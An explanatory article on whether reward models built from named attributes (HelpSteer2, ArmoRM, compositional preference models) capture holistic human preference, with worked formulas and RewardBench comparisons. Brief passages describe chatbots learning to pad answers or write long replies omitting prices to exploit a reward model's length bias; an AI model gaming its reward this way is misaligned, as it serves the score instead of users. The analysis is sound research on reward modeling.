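# Whether fixed lists of named attributes can capture holistic human preference

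## What it means for a list of attributes to capture a preference

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use the scores mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate responses. Quirks in the scoring can therefore affect how the chatbot responds. For example, training against a reward model that favors long answers tends to produce a chatbot that pads its answers.

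Most reward models give each response a single number. Others score several named attributes and combine the scores into one reward, so that people can see why a response scored well. Named attributes are qualities with human-readable labels, such as correctness or verbosity. But people often choose one response over another as a whole, without scoring separate qualities. This overall choice is a holistic preference, and it is an open question how much of it a fixed list of attributes can capture.

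### From preference pairs to a reward

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers usually collect preference pairs: annotators read a prompt with two or more responses and pick the better one, and researchers store the prompt with the chosen response and a rejected one. The record normally leaves out the annotator's reasons.

Developers turn these records into a score with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

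P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and the formula gives a 77% chance that a person prefers A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more. The result is a scalar reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

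Adding ten points to both rewards would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the formula does not imply that human values are literally scalar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single scalar reward determines them, that only the difference in reward matters, and that choices are independent across pairs, whoever the annotator is. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

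A scalar reward model predicts choices without explaining them, and the data are part of what makes them hard to explain. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't show which differences mattered. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An onlooker credits the small classes and the liberal arts focus, and never considers that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, treats all the differences in its input as equally plausible causes.

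### What a decomposed reward model adds

A decomposed reward model scores several named attributes and combines them into one reward. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, lists both scalar and decomposed designs as in production use. Decomposition builds the explanation of a reward into the model. Other methods, which *RewardExplainer* (2026) surveys, explain a finished reward model by rewriting responses and seeing how the reward changes.

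For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each response. The team then built decomposed models by training language models to reproduce the ratings, with one output per attribute. In the finished dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, but only 0.060 with verbosity. Helpfulness is close to an overall verdict, so including it as an attribute puts much of the holistic judgment back into the list.

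Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue for decomposition with an example in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, which introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attributes. In the example, 40% of a response's score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. Anyone who can see that split can recognize a bias toward length and adjust the model to score on helpfulness alone. A scalar model could return the same total without showing how it was reached.

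### Three meanings of "capture"

The claim that a list of attributes captures a preference can be about prediction, description or auditing. The predictive claim is that a model given only the attribute scores can forecast which response people will choose. The descriptive claim is that the attributes are the reasons people chose as they did. The auditing claim is that a person can use the attribute scores to check why the model gave a reward and whether it should have.

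A hypothetical case shows how prediction can succeed while description and auditing fail. A hotel-booking company collects 100 preference pairs for its chatbot. In every pair, one reply states the full price with fees and the other does not, and travelers choose the full-price reply 90 times. The full-price replies are also a sentence or two longer. The company's reward model scores correctness, politeness and verbosity. All the replies are correct and polite, so training puts a large positive weight on verbosity, and the model predicts 90 of the 100 choices.

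No traveler cared about length, so the list gives the wrong reason for their preference. An auditor who inspects one of these rewards will find almost all of the difference in score between the replies under "verbosity". If she suspects padding and sets that weight to zero, the replies will get nearly the same score. If she leaves the weight alone, the chatbot may learn to write long replies that omit the price. The breakdown accurately shows how the model calculated the reward, but she can't use it for its intended purpose of checking whether the reward was deserved.

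Researchers have encountered milder versions of this. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, and subtracted a penalty from each score to cancel the correlation. When a score carries information beyond the attribute it is named for, this is called leakage. Weights can also be misleading. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how evaluators such as hotel guests and peer reviewers combine scores on separate criteria into an overall score. It proves that a fitted weighted sum can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when the true relationship is more complex and the sample is unbalanced.

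*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether attributes describe people's reasons for a preference. The researchers used a neural network to find features, such as the use of emojis, on which the two responses in a pair differ. In one dataset, some annotators had written down why they chose a response. The researchers prompted a language model to check whether each explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. It found at least one match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. Features that help predict choices therefore overlap with stated reasons well beyond chance, though far from completely. The unmatched explanations are hard to interpret because written explanations are brief and people often misjudge their own motives. Movva and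 colleagues treat the features as correlates of choice and do not claim that they are causes.

### The residual

The residual is the part of a preference that the named attributes and their aggregation rule do not account for. (An aggregation rule is the formula or network that turns attribute scores into one reward.) When one person compares two responses, the strength of the preference for one over the other can be written as

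preference = combined attribute scores + shared but unnamed part + differences between people + noise

The combined attribute scores capture as much of the preference as any aggregation rule could extract from the list. The shared but unnamed part is whatever else influences people's preferences in general, such as the full price in the hotel case. Differences between people are each person's departures from the general tendency, which average to zero over the population. Noise is the variation that would appear if the same person made the same choice again, because of slips, fatigue or near-ties.

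Only shared preferences that the list doesn't name are evidence against it. No model can predict noise. Differences between people are a reason to personalize rewards, even when they concern a quality the list omits, because any model that gives everyone the same reward, scalar or not, will miss them. But an unrestricted scalar model trained on the same pairs could learn the shared preferences, so the gap in predictive accuracy between it and an attribute model roughly measures what the list has missed.

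Even a complete list of attributes can predict choices poorly when those choices are partly random. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on inferring people's values from a few survey answers, simulates diners who choose between food suggestions based only on their taste for spiciness and for vegetarian food, with some randomness added. The list of two attributes is therefore complete, but a method that knows each diner's exact tastes can predict only 66% of the choices.

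Studies disagree about how much one person's preferences deviate from the population's. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward into a population part and a personal deviation, and fitted both to recorded human choices. In a dataset called Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method recovered personal tastes planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong ones, but it might miss weaker or differently encoded ones. However, Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on the same dataset by learning separate weights for each annotator over a few subjective features.

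Dataset builders face the same ambiguity when they clean their data. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, though they recognized that disagreement can reflect taste as well as misunderstanding. This kind of cleaning removes personal differences along with noise, so the dataset shows more agreement than there was among the annotators.

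Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences in which a higher score on an attribute never makes an option less preferred, every weighted sum of the scores predicts the preference about as badly as random guessing. If researchers combine the scores with a poor rule, its errors will look like a missing attribute.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench, a test of reward models, in 2024. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced its successor, describes it as the most widely used such test. Each RewardBench item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right, and guessing yields 50%. In RewardBench 2, most items have one correct response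 and three incorrect ones, and the model must score the correct one highest, so guessing yields 25%.

| Benchmark | Category | Items | What makes a response the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | It comes from a stronger model or has a much higher rating |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, it follows the instruction, while the other response misses it in a subtle way |
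| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | Its code or mathematics is correct |
| RewardBench | Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Mostly, people preferred it in an older dataset |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Two LLM judges independently found it accurate |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program confirms that it meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
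| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | Its answer is correct |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | It answers the question, while the others drift off it |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any color of the rainbow |

The overall RewardBench score averages its categories, with Prior Sets given half weight. Some researchers leave Prior Sets out, so published scores for the same model can differ. ArmoRM, for example, scores 89.0 with Prior Sets and 90.8 without it. RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally. One of them, Ties, has its own scoring rule: every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers.

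Few of these labels record a free human choice. Outside Prior Sets, about 87% of RewardBench's 2,985 items test safety, correct code or mathematics, or instruction following. Prior Sets comes closest to holistic preference, but Lambert and colleagues halved its weight because of noise and loosely defined tasks. They also note that accuracy on older preference test sets of this sort peaks between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues chose objective labels to avoid prescribing subjective preferences. An attribute list that includes correctness and safety suits such labels almost by design, so a high score is only indirect evidence about holistic preference. It is still some evidence, because across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on a separate test built from human votes.

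By contrast, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, since correctness might dominate the labels, and studied the remaining choices. They report their results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For preference data, a pair of responses is positive if the person chose the first and negative if they chose the second. The model ranks the pairs by its estimated probability that the first response was chosen.

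Suppose the model gives estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three pairs in which the first response won, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two pairs in which it lost. Matching each win with each loss makes six comparisons. The win has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Accuracy depends on which side of 0.5 each estimate falls. The model is right on three of the five pairs, so its accuracy is 60%. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore not the same result as an accuracy of 70%.

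## How attribute scores are turned into one reward

Building a decomposed reward model takes four steps. Someone chooses the attribute names, raters score example responses on each attribute, a model learns to predict those scores for new responses, and an aggregation rule combines the predictions into one reward. Holistic preference can enter at any of these steps, so a model whose reward looks like a sum of separate qualities may still depend heavily on it.

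### Choosing and rating the attributes

Researchers usually choose the attributes themselves. In *HelpSteer*, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging helpfulness by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They reasoned that users need answers to be correct and coherent before they can trust them, that people tend to trust expert writing, and that earlier studies had linked longer answers to human preference. They left out creativity and humor, which the older Open Assistant dataset had used, because those qualities improve a story but not a text classification. In Open Assistant, the correlation with overall quality was only 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humor. But a correlation across all prompts can be low even when a quality matters a great deal for a few of them, and the team acknowledged that its list was not exhaustive.

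About 200 annotators in the United States rated HelpSteer's responses from 0 to 4 on the four attributes and on overall helpfulness. For HelpSteer2, Zhilin Wang and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the finished dataset, kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Annotators thus agreed more on helpfulness, which is close to an overall verdict, than on most of the narrower qualities. The gap is partly due to cleaning, which removed samples where the helpfulness ratings clashed. Coherence ratings also averaged 3.6 out of 4, which left little variation for annotators to agree on. But verbosity, coherence and complexity had the lowest agreement even before cleaning, so the attributes that look most like separate measurements also had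 the noisiest ratings.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 rated about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it a written description of each score level, showed it four responses to the same prompt at once, and had it write a rationale for every score. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but the HelpSteer team objected that such ratings are hard to trust unless people check them.

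Attributes with the same name can measure different things. A separate team led by Haoxiang Wang built ArmoRM, which takes its attributes from eight existing datasets. Two of these, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, have a helpfulness rating, and the team kept the two ratings as separate attributes because different raters had followed different instructions.

### Learning to predict the ratings

A language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, f(x, y), which is its internal representation of the text. To predict the ratings, researchers add a linear layer that computes one weighted sum of those numbers for each attribute:

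r_i(x, y) = w_i · f(x, y)

Training adjusts the weights w_i to reduce the squared difference between each prediction and the actual rating. If annotators gave a response 3 for correctness and the model predicts 2.4, the penalty is 0.36. In HelpSteer2, training also adjusts the underlying language model, so its internal representation changes to fit the five ratings.

Ratings carry information that preference pairs lose. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues point out that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also have a fixed scale. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means "extremely helpful" for any prompt, while a Bradley-Terry reward can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward for another response to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up from the NVIDIA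 team, that rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, so a reward of −5 alone doesn't show whether a response is good.

### Fixed weights

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each predicted rating by a constant and adds up the results:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)

For the 70-billion-parameter version of the HelpSteer2 model, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. An example from the HelpSteer2 annotation guidelines shows how the rule works. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." If the model predicted the guidelines' ratings exactly, the rewards would be as follows.

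| Attribute | Weight | Rating of "No" | Rating of the full sentence | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 3 | +0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 2 | +0.80 |
| Reward | | 7.60 | 6.70 | +0.90 |

The short answer gets the higher reward, mainly because it is short. But the team dropped complexity and verbosity from the sum when it used the model to train chatbots. Without them, the rewards are 7.60 and 6.95, and the whole difference comes from helpfulness. The guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so in this case the breakdown shows only that the better response is better overall.

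The weights come from overall verdicts too. Zhilin Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench. Because the search set just five weights using nearly 3,000 test items, it probably inflated the model's measured accuracy only a little. But it tied the weights to RewardBench's particular mix of safety, code, mathematics and chat. A separate search for the 340-billion-parameter version gave somewhat different values, such as 0.74 for correctness and −0.33 for verbosity.

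Researchers can avoid fitting weights by making them all equal. Cui and colleagues averaged GPT-4's ratings of four aspects and used the averages, along with other preference data, to train a scalar reward model. It predicted 71.0% of human choices on average across four datasets. A version that used GPT-4's single overall score instead predicted 69.9%, and most of the difference came from one dataset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the slight advantage of separate aspects may come from seeing the alternatives, because GPT-4 saw four responses when it rated the aspects but only one when it gave the overall score.

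### Weights fitted to overall choices

Another approach is to learn the weights from recorded preferences. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, wrote 13 questions about a response and prompted a language model to answer each with a number from 1 to 10. The questions cover whether the response:

- is helpful, specific, factually correct and relevant
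- is readable, easy to understand and detailed enough
- reflects the user's intent, context and individual preferences
- is biased, repetitive or too long

The researchers added the response's length as a fourteenth feature, rescaled every feature to have the same average and spread, and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[λ₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + λ₁₄(r₁₄(A) − r₁₄(B))]))

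This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward restricted to a weighted sum of the 14 features. Each coefficient λ measures how strongly one feature affects the preference when the others are equal. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, for example, helpfulness had a coefficient of 0.246. If two responses differ only in helpfulness, by one standard deviation, the more helpful one has a predicted 56% chance of being preferred.

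The coefficients are easy to misread. The feature called "biased" has a positive coefficient, but a score of 10 on it means "not biased at all". The coefficients also depend on the rater. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with Flan-T5, a smaller model from Google, and kept the choices and questions the same, the coefficient for helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037, and the one for readability changed from 0.184 to −0.120. Go and colleagues describe the order of the coefficients as generally consistent, apart from a few features. Most features are positively correlated, and when two features rise and fall together, weight can shift between them with little effect on the regression's predictions. A small coefficient is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about a quality.

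To compare their method with a standard scalar model, Go and colleagues trained both on the same data, using the same 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5. The data came from HH-RLHF, which records choices between chatbot responses, and SHP, which draws on replies to Reddit posts. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and Anthropic's language model Claude 2 compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the pick, with standard errors where the researchers repeated the trial.

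| Reward model that made the pick | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 features, scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% (± 3.4) | 58.0% (± 4.5) |
| Helpfulness alone, scored by Flan-T5 | 70.7% (± 3.0) | not reported |
| Standard scalar model, same data | 58.8% (± 3.0) | 56.4% (± 3.7) |
| Scalar model trained on much more data | 82.9% (± 5.0) | 61.9% (± 6.0) |

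On HH-RLHF, the 14 features beat the standard model by about 15 points. On SHP, the gap between the two Flan-T5 models is too small to distinguish from chance. Decomposition does not seem to be the main reason for the gain on HH-RLHF, since a single broad question about helpfulness achieved about three quarters of it. The other 13 features added 3.5 points, roughly one standard error. Go and colleagues suggest that their training set may have been too small for the standard model, while a prompted language model can draw on everything it learned beforehand. Consistent with that explanation, the scalar model with more training data did at least as well on HH-RLHF as any version with named features.

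The evaluation may also have favored the features, because the researchers prompted Claude 2 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of the responses, and all four have close counterparts among the 14 features. A test with people who simply chose the response they liked better might have shown a smaller advantage.

There is stronger evidence that a short list makes a reward model harder to exploit. Go and colleagues treated an existing scalar model as the ground truth for quality and trained the other models on its labels. They picked each trained model's highest-scoring response from increasingly large batches and checked whether the ground-truth score rose too. On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 for the 14 features with Flan-T5 and 0.67 for the standard model. On SHP, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.06. The standard model had billions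 of parameters that could fit accidental patterns in its training data, while the feature model had 14. Restricting a model to a short list may miss part of a preference, but it also excludes some of the noise.

### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight gives an attribute the same importance for every prompt. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues consider this too rigid, arguing that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a harmful response and much less when a student wants help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore uses a gating network that sets the weights for each prompt.

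The team started from a scalar reward model based on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. They froze its main body, the backbone, and fitted a new linear layer that predicts 19 ratings. Five of these come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset about computer code. One covers safety, and three are general scores from three other datasets. The team rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Each response had ratings for only a few of the 19 attributes, so the team left the missing ones out of the training. Because the backbone was frozen, the fitting was an ordinary linear regression that ran on a CPU.

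The verbosity penalty mentioned earlier comes next. The gate's weights can't be negative, so the gate could not subtract the bias itself, and the team corrected each score first:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

The penalty λ_i differs for each attribute and makes the rank correlation between the corrected score and verbosity zero across UltraFeedback. If a response scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for verbosity, and the penalty is 0.4, its corrected score is 0.6. The correction removes the correlation across the whole dataset, but a corrected score may still rise or fall with length within a particular kind of prompt. The correction also lowers the score of a response that is long because it contains more correct information.

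The gate is a small neural network that takes the backbone's representation of the prompt, f(x), and produces one number z_i for each attribute. A softmax function then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

g_i(x) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_19))

The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores:

R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁′(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉′(x, y)

To train the gate, the team froze everything else and applied the Bradley-Terry model to ten datasets of preference pairs. The reward gaps are small because the weights add up to 1 and the ratings lie between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.03 would give the higher-scoring response only a 51% chance of winning, so the team multiplied the gap by a scaling factor, which started at 100 and changed during training. At 100, the same gap gives a 95% chance.

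Each weight in the final sum depends on both the gate and the correction. The correction subtracts some of the verbosity score from each score it adjusts, so verbosity can end up with a negative weight even though the gate produces only positive ones. ArmoRM's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, gives an example in which the largest weight is 0.199, for code complexity, and the next largest in absolute value is −0.109, for verbosity.

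Weights that change with the prompt make the model's internals harder to study. In a scalar reward model, the reward is a single fixed weighted sum of the internal representation, so researchers can trace how each part of the network contributes to it. ArmoRM uses a different sum for each prompt. The software library *reward-lens* averages the 19 attribute directions, which gives researchers a fixed direction to analyze but leaves out the gate.

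*Mecellem Models* (2026) adopts this design for Muhakim, a reward model for Turkish legal text with five quality scores and a gate trained on preference pairs. Its gate contains several expert networks that specialize in different legal types, and only the most relevant ones contribute to the weights for a given prompt.

### How a gate can reverse a choice

Suppose a reward model scores helpfulness, correctness and safety from 0 to 1. One user asks for a week of dinner ideas, and another asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Each user gets two replies. In both cases, reply A scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for safety, and reply B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

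| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on correctness | Weight on safety | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cooked rice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

A wins for the dinner ideas and B wins for the rice only because the gate weights the attributes differently. These weights seem sensible, since a factual mistake about stored rice could make someone ill. But the result for the dinner ideas is fragile. If the gate had put 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.4 on correctness, B would have won by 0.75 to 0.73. An auditor can see that the weight on helpfulness was 0.6, but the list of attributes doesn't explain why it wasn't 0.5. The gating network computes that weight from parameters that have no names. ArmoRM's gate has about six million of them, based on the dimensions that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues give.

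The gate receives only the prompt, so it gives both responses the same weights and can't reward one of them for a quality missing from the list. Its weights are never negative, so a response with higher corrected scores on every attribute always wins. The gate can reverse a choice only when each response is better on some attribute, but with 19 overlapping attributes, that is probably true of many pairs.

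An unnamed quality can still influence the gate indirectly. In the earlier hotel-booking chatbot example, travelers preferred replies that stated the full price, but the list had no attribute for this. A gate could learn, for hotel prompts only, to put more weight on whichever named score happened to be higher for the full-price replies. The model would then predict the travelers' choices better, but its breakdown would show the wrong attribute as the reason for them.

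### Where holistic judgment enters

ArmoRM's backbone had already been trained to predict which response people would prefer before the team fitted any attribute. All 19 scores are weighted sums of the backbone's internal representation, so a score labeled "correctness" may draw on features that track general appeal. The scores can still be meaningful, because the backbone also retains what Llama 3 learned from ordinary text, and the regression can pick out the parts that best match each rating. But the ratings could not change the backbone, as they could in HelpSteer2, whose 70-billion-parameter model started from a version of Llama 3 without preference training. Prompted raters don't avoid the problem either, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences before Go and colleagues used it to score their features.

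In all the fitted rules, the weights are a second source of holistic judgment. HelpSteer2's weights came from a search on RewardBench, the compositional model's coefficients from people's choices, and ArmoRM's gate from about a million preference pairs. It is reasonable to learn weights this way, because a list of qualities doesn't determine how much each one matters. The concern is that the weights can learn more than each attribute's average importance. Five constants can express little else, but a network with millions of parameters can learn a separate trade-off for each kind of prompt. Some of the 
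preferences also aren't human, since about a third of the pairs used to train ArmoRM's gate come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings.

Some items on the lists are themselves overall ratings. ArmoRM's 19 attributes include "ultrafeedback-overall-score" and "argilla-overall-quality". Two more, "prometheus-score" and "argilla-judge-lm", have names that don't identify any quality. UltraFeedback's overall score came from a separate prompt, in which Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 write feedback on a response and then rate its overall quality from 1 to 10. If the gate put all its weight on that score, ArmoRM would work like a scalar model and the other 18 scores would go unused.

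HelpSteer's "helpfulness" is also close to an overall verdict, though less obviously, because the word sounds like one quality among several. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated two responses separately and also stated which they preferred overall and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. The match is not perfect, partly because whole-number ratings are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. But the match is close enough that Wang and colleagues also trained a model on helpfulness alone, which removed the need for an aggregation rule and did no worse on RewardBench.

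In the original HelpSteer data, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. This figure may overstate how much the four attributes explain, because annotators rated them together with helpfulness, and a good overall impression can raise every rating. The other 27% is a mixture of inconsistent rating, effects that a weighted sum can't express, and whatever else annotators found helpful. Adding helpfulness to the list of attributes includes that remainder in the model but doesn't explain it.

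Overall ratings are easy to spot. An auditor can add up the weights the gate gives them for a given prompt to see how much of the reward comes from items that name no specific quality. But overall preference may also be mixed into every score in the backbone, and she has no similarly simple way to check for that.

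## Accuracy of attribute-based and single-score models on RewardBench

Published attribute-based and single-score models usually also differ in their base language model and training data, and either difference can change a RewardBench score by several points. The most informative comparisons keep both the same.

### A comparison matched for data

HelpSteer2-Preference provides the most closely matched comparison because it has both attribute ratings and overall choices for the same pairs of responses. Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained attribute models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the choices, starting all of them from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The match isn't perfect, because the team trained the Bradley-Terry models on 6,766 pairs after leaving out those that had no clear winner or that split the annotators.

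An ordinary Bradley-Terry model ignores how strong a preference was. The team's best version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Each overall score below is the average of the four category scores, excluding Prior Sets.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes, combined in a weighted sum | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
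| Helpfulness rating alone | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, using strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using strength, started from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same model after weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Only the five-attribute model scores several attributes separately. The helpfulness model outputs a single number, so it works like a scalar model. Weight extrapolation moves the helpfulness model's parameters further in the direction that Bradley-Terry training changed them.

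Most of the gaps in the overall column are too small to mean much. The four categories contain 2,985 items. If those items are a random sample of possible items, an overall score near 93 has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.8 points if their mistakes were unrelated, but it is somewhat lower in practice because the models tend to miss the same items. The 0.3-point gap between the five-attribute model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch is therefore not evidence that either design is more accurate, and neither is the 0.6-point gap between using the five attributes and using helpfulness alone.

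The 1.7-point gap between the five-attribute model and the final model is harder to explain by the selection of items. But the final model learned from both the helpfulness ratings and the choices, while the five-attribute model learned only from ratings. The team also tried nearly 30 extrapolation factors before settling on 1.52. The result shows that ratings and choices contain complementary information, which is how Zhilin Wang and colleagues interpret it, but it doesn't show that an attribute model trained on both would have done worse.

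The training method affected scores more than splitting preference into attributes did. Using the strength of preferences in training raised the Bradley-Terry model's score by 1.2 points, four times the gap between the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch and the five-attribute model. Without preference strength, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly below the five-attribute model.

The researchers also trained a model to write a comparison of the two responses, in the style of the annotators' written justifications, and then pick the better one. It scored 88.1, while a version trained to pick the better response without giving reasons scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that a model can infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by learning from people's explanations. They caution that the justifications were free-form and the dataset was small, so more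 structured explanations might have helped more.

In their summary of the trade-offs, the researchers rank Bradley-Terry models first for accuracy and attribute models a close second. They recommend Bradley-Terry models for RLHF. For filtering training data, they prefer attribute models, whose fixed scale lets a developer set a minimum score.

### ArmoRM and its backbone

ArmoRM appears to show a much larger effect, and in favor of attributes. It scores 89.0 on RewardBench with Prior Sets included, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scores 83.6. The last column of the table shows each category's weighted contribution to the 5.4-point gap.

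| Category | Bradley-Terry backbone | ArmoRM | Difference | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 | +2.6 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 | +2.4 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Nearly all of ArmoRM's gain over its backbone comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning. In Chat, ArmoRM gets about nine more of the 358 items wrong than its backbone does. In Prior Sets, where most labels record what people chose, the two models score almost the same.

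Haoxiang Wang and colleagues take the overall gap as evidence that the attribute scores and the gate are effective. But ArmoRM also had far more data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, count 585,400 rated examples used to train its attribute scores and about a million preference pairs used to train its gate, in addition to whatever the backbone had already learned. The comparison doesn't include a single-score output trained on the same frozen backbone with the same million pairs, which would help separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

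Another model in the ArmoRM paper, also based on Llama 3 8B, has no attributes but reads both responses together and predicts which is better. It scores 94.7 in Reasoning, so a model can achieve about three quarters of ArmoRM's gain there without a list of attributes. Five of ArmoRM's attributes come from a dataset about code, and code makes up a large part of the Reasoning category, which is another reason to suspect that the gain comes from the data.

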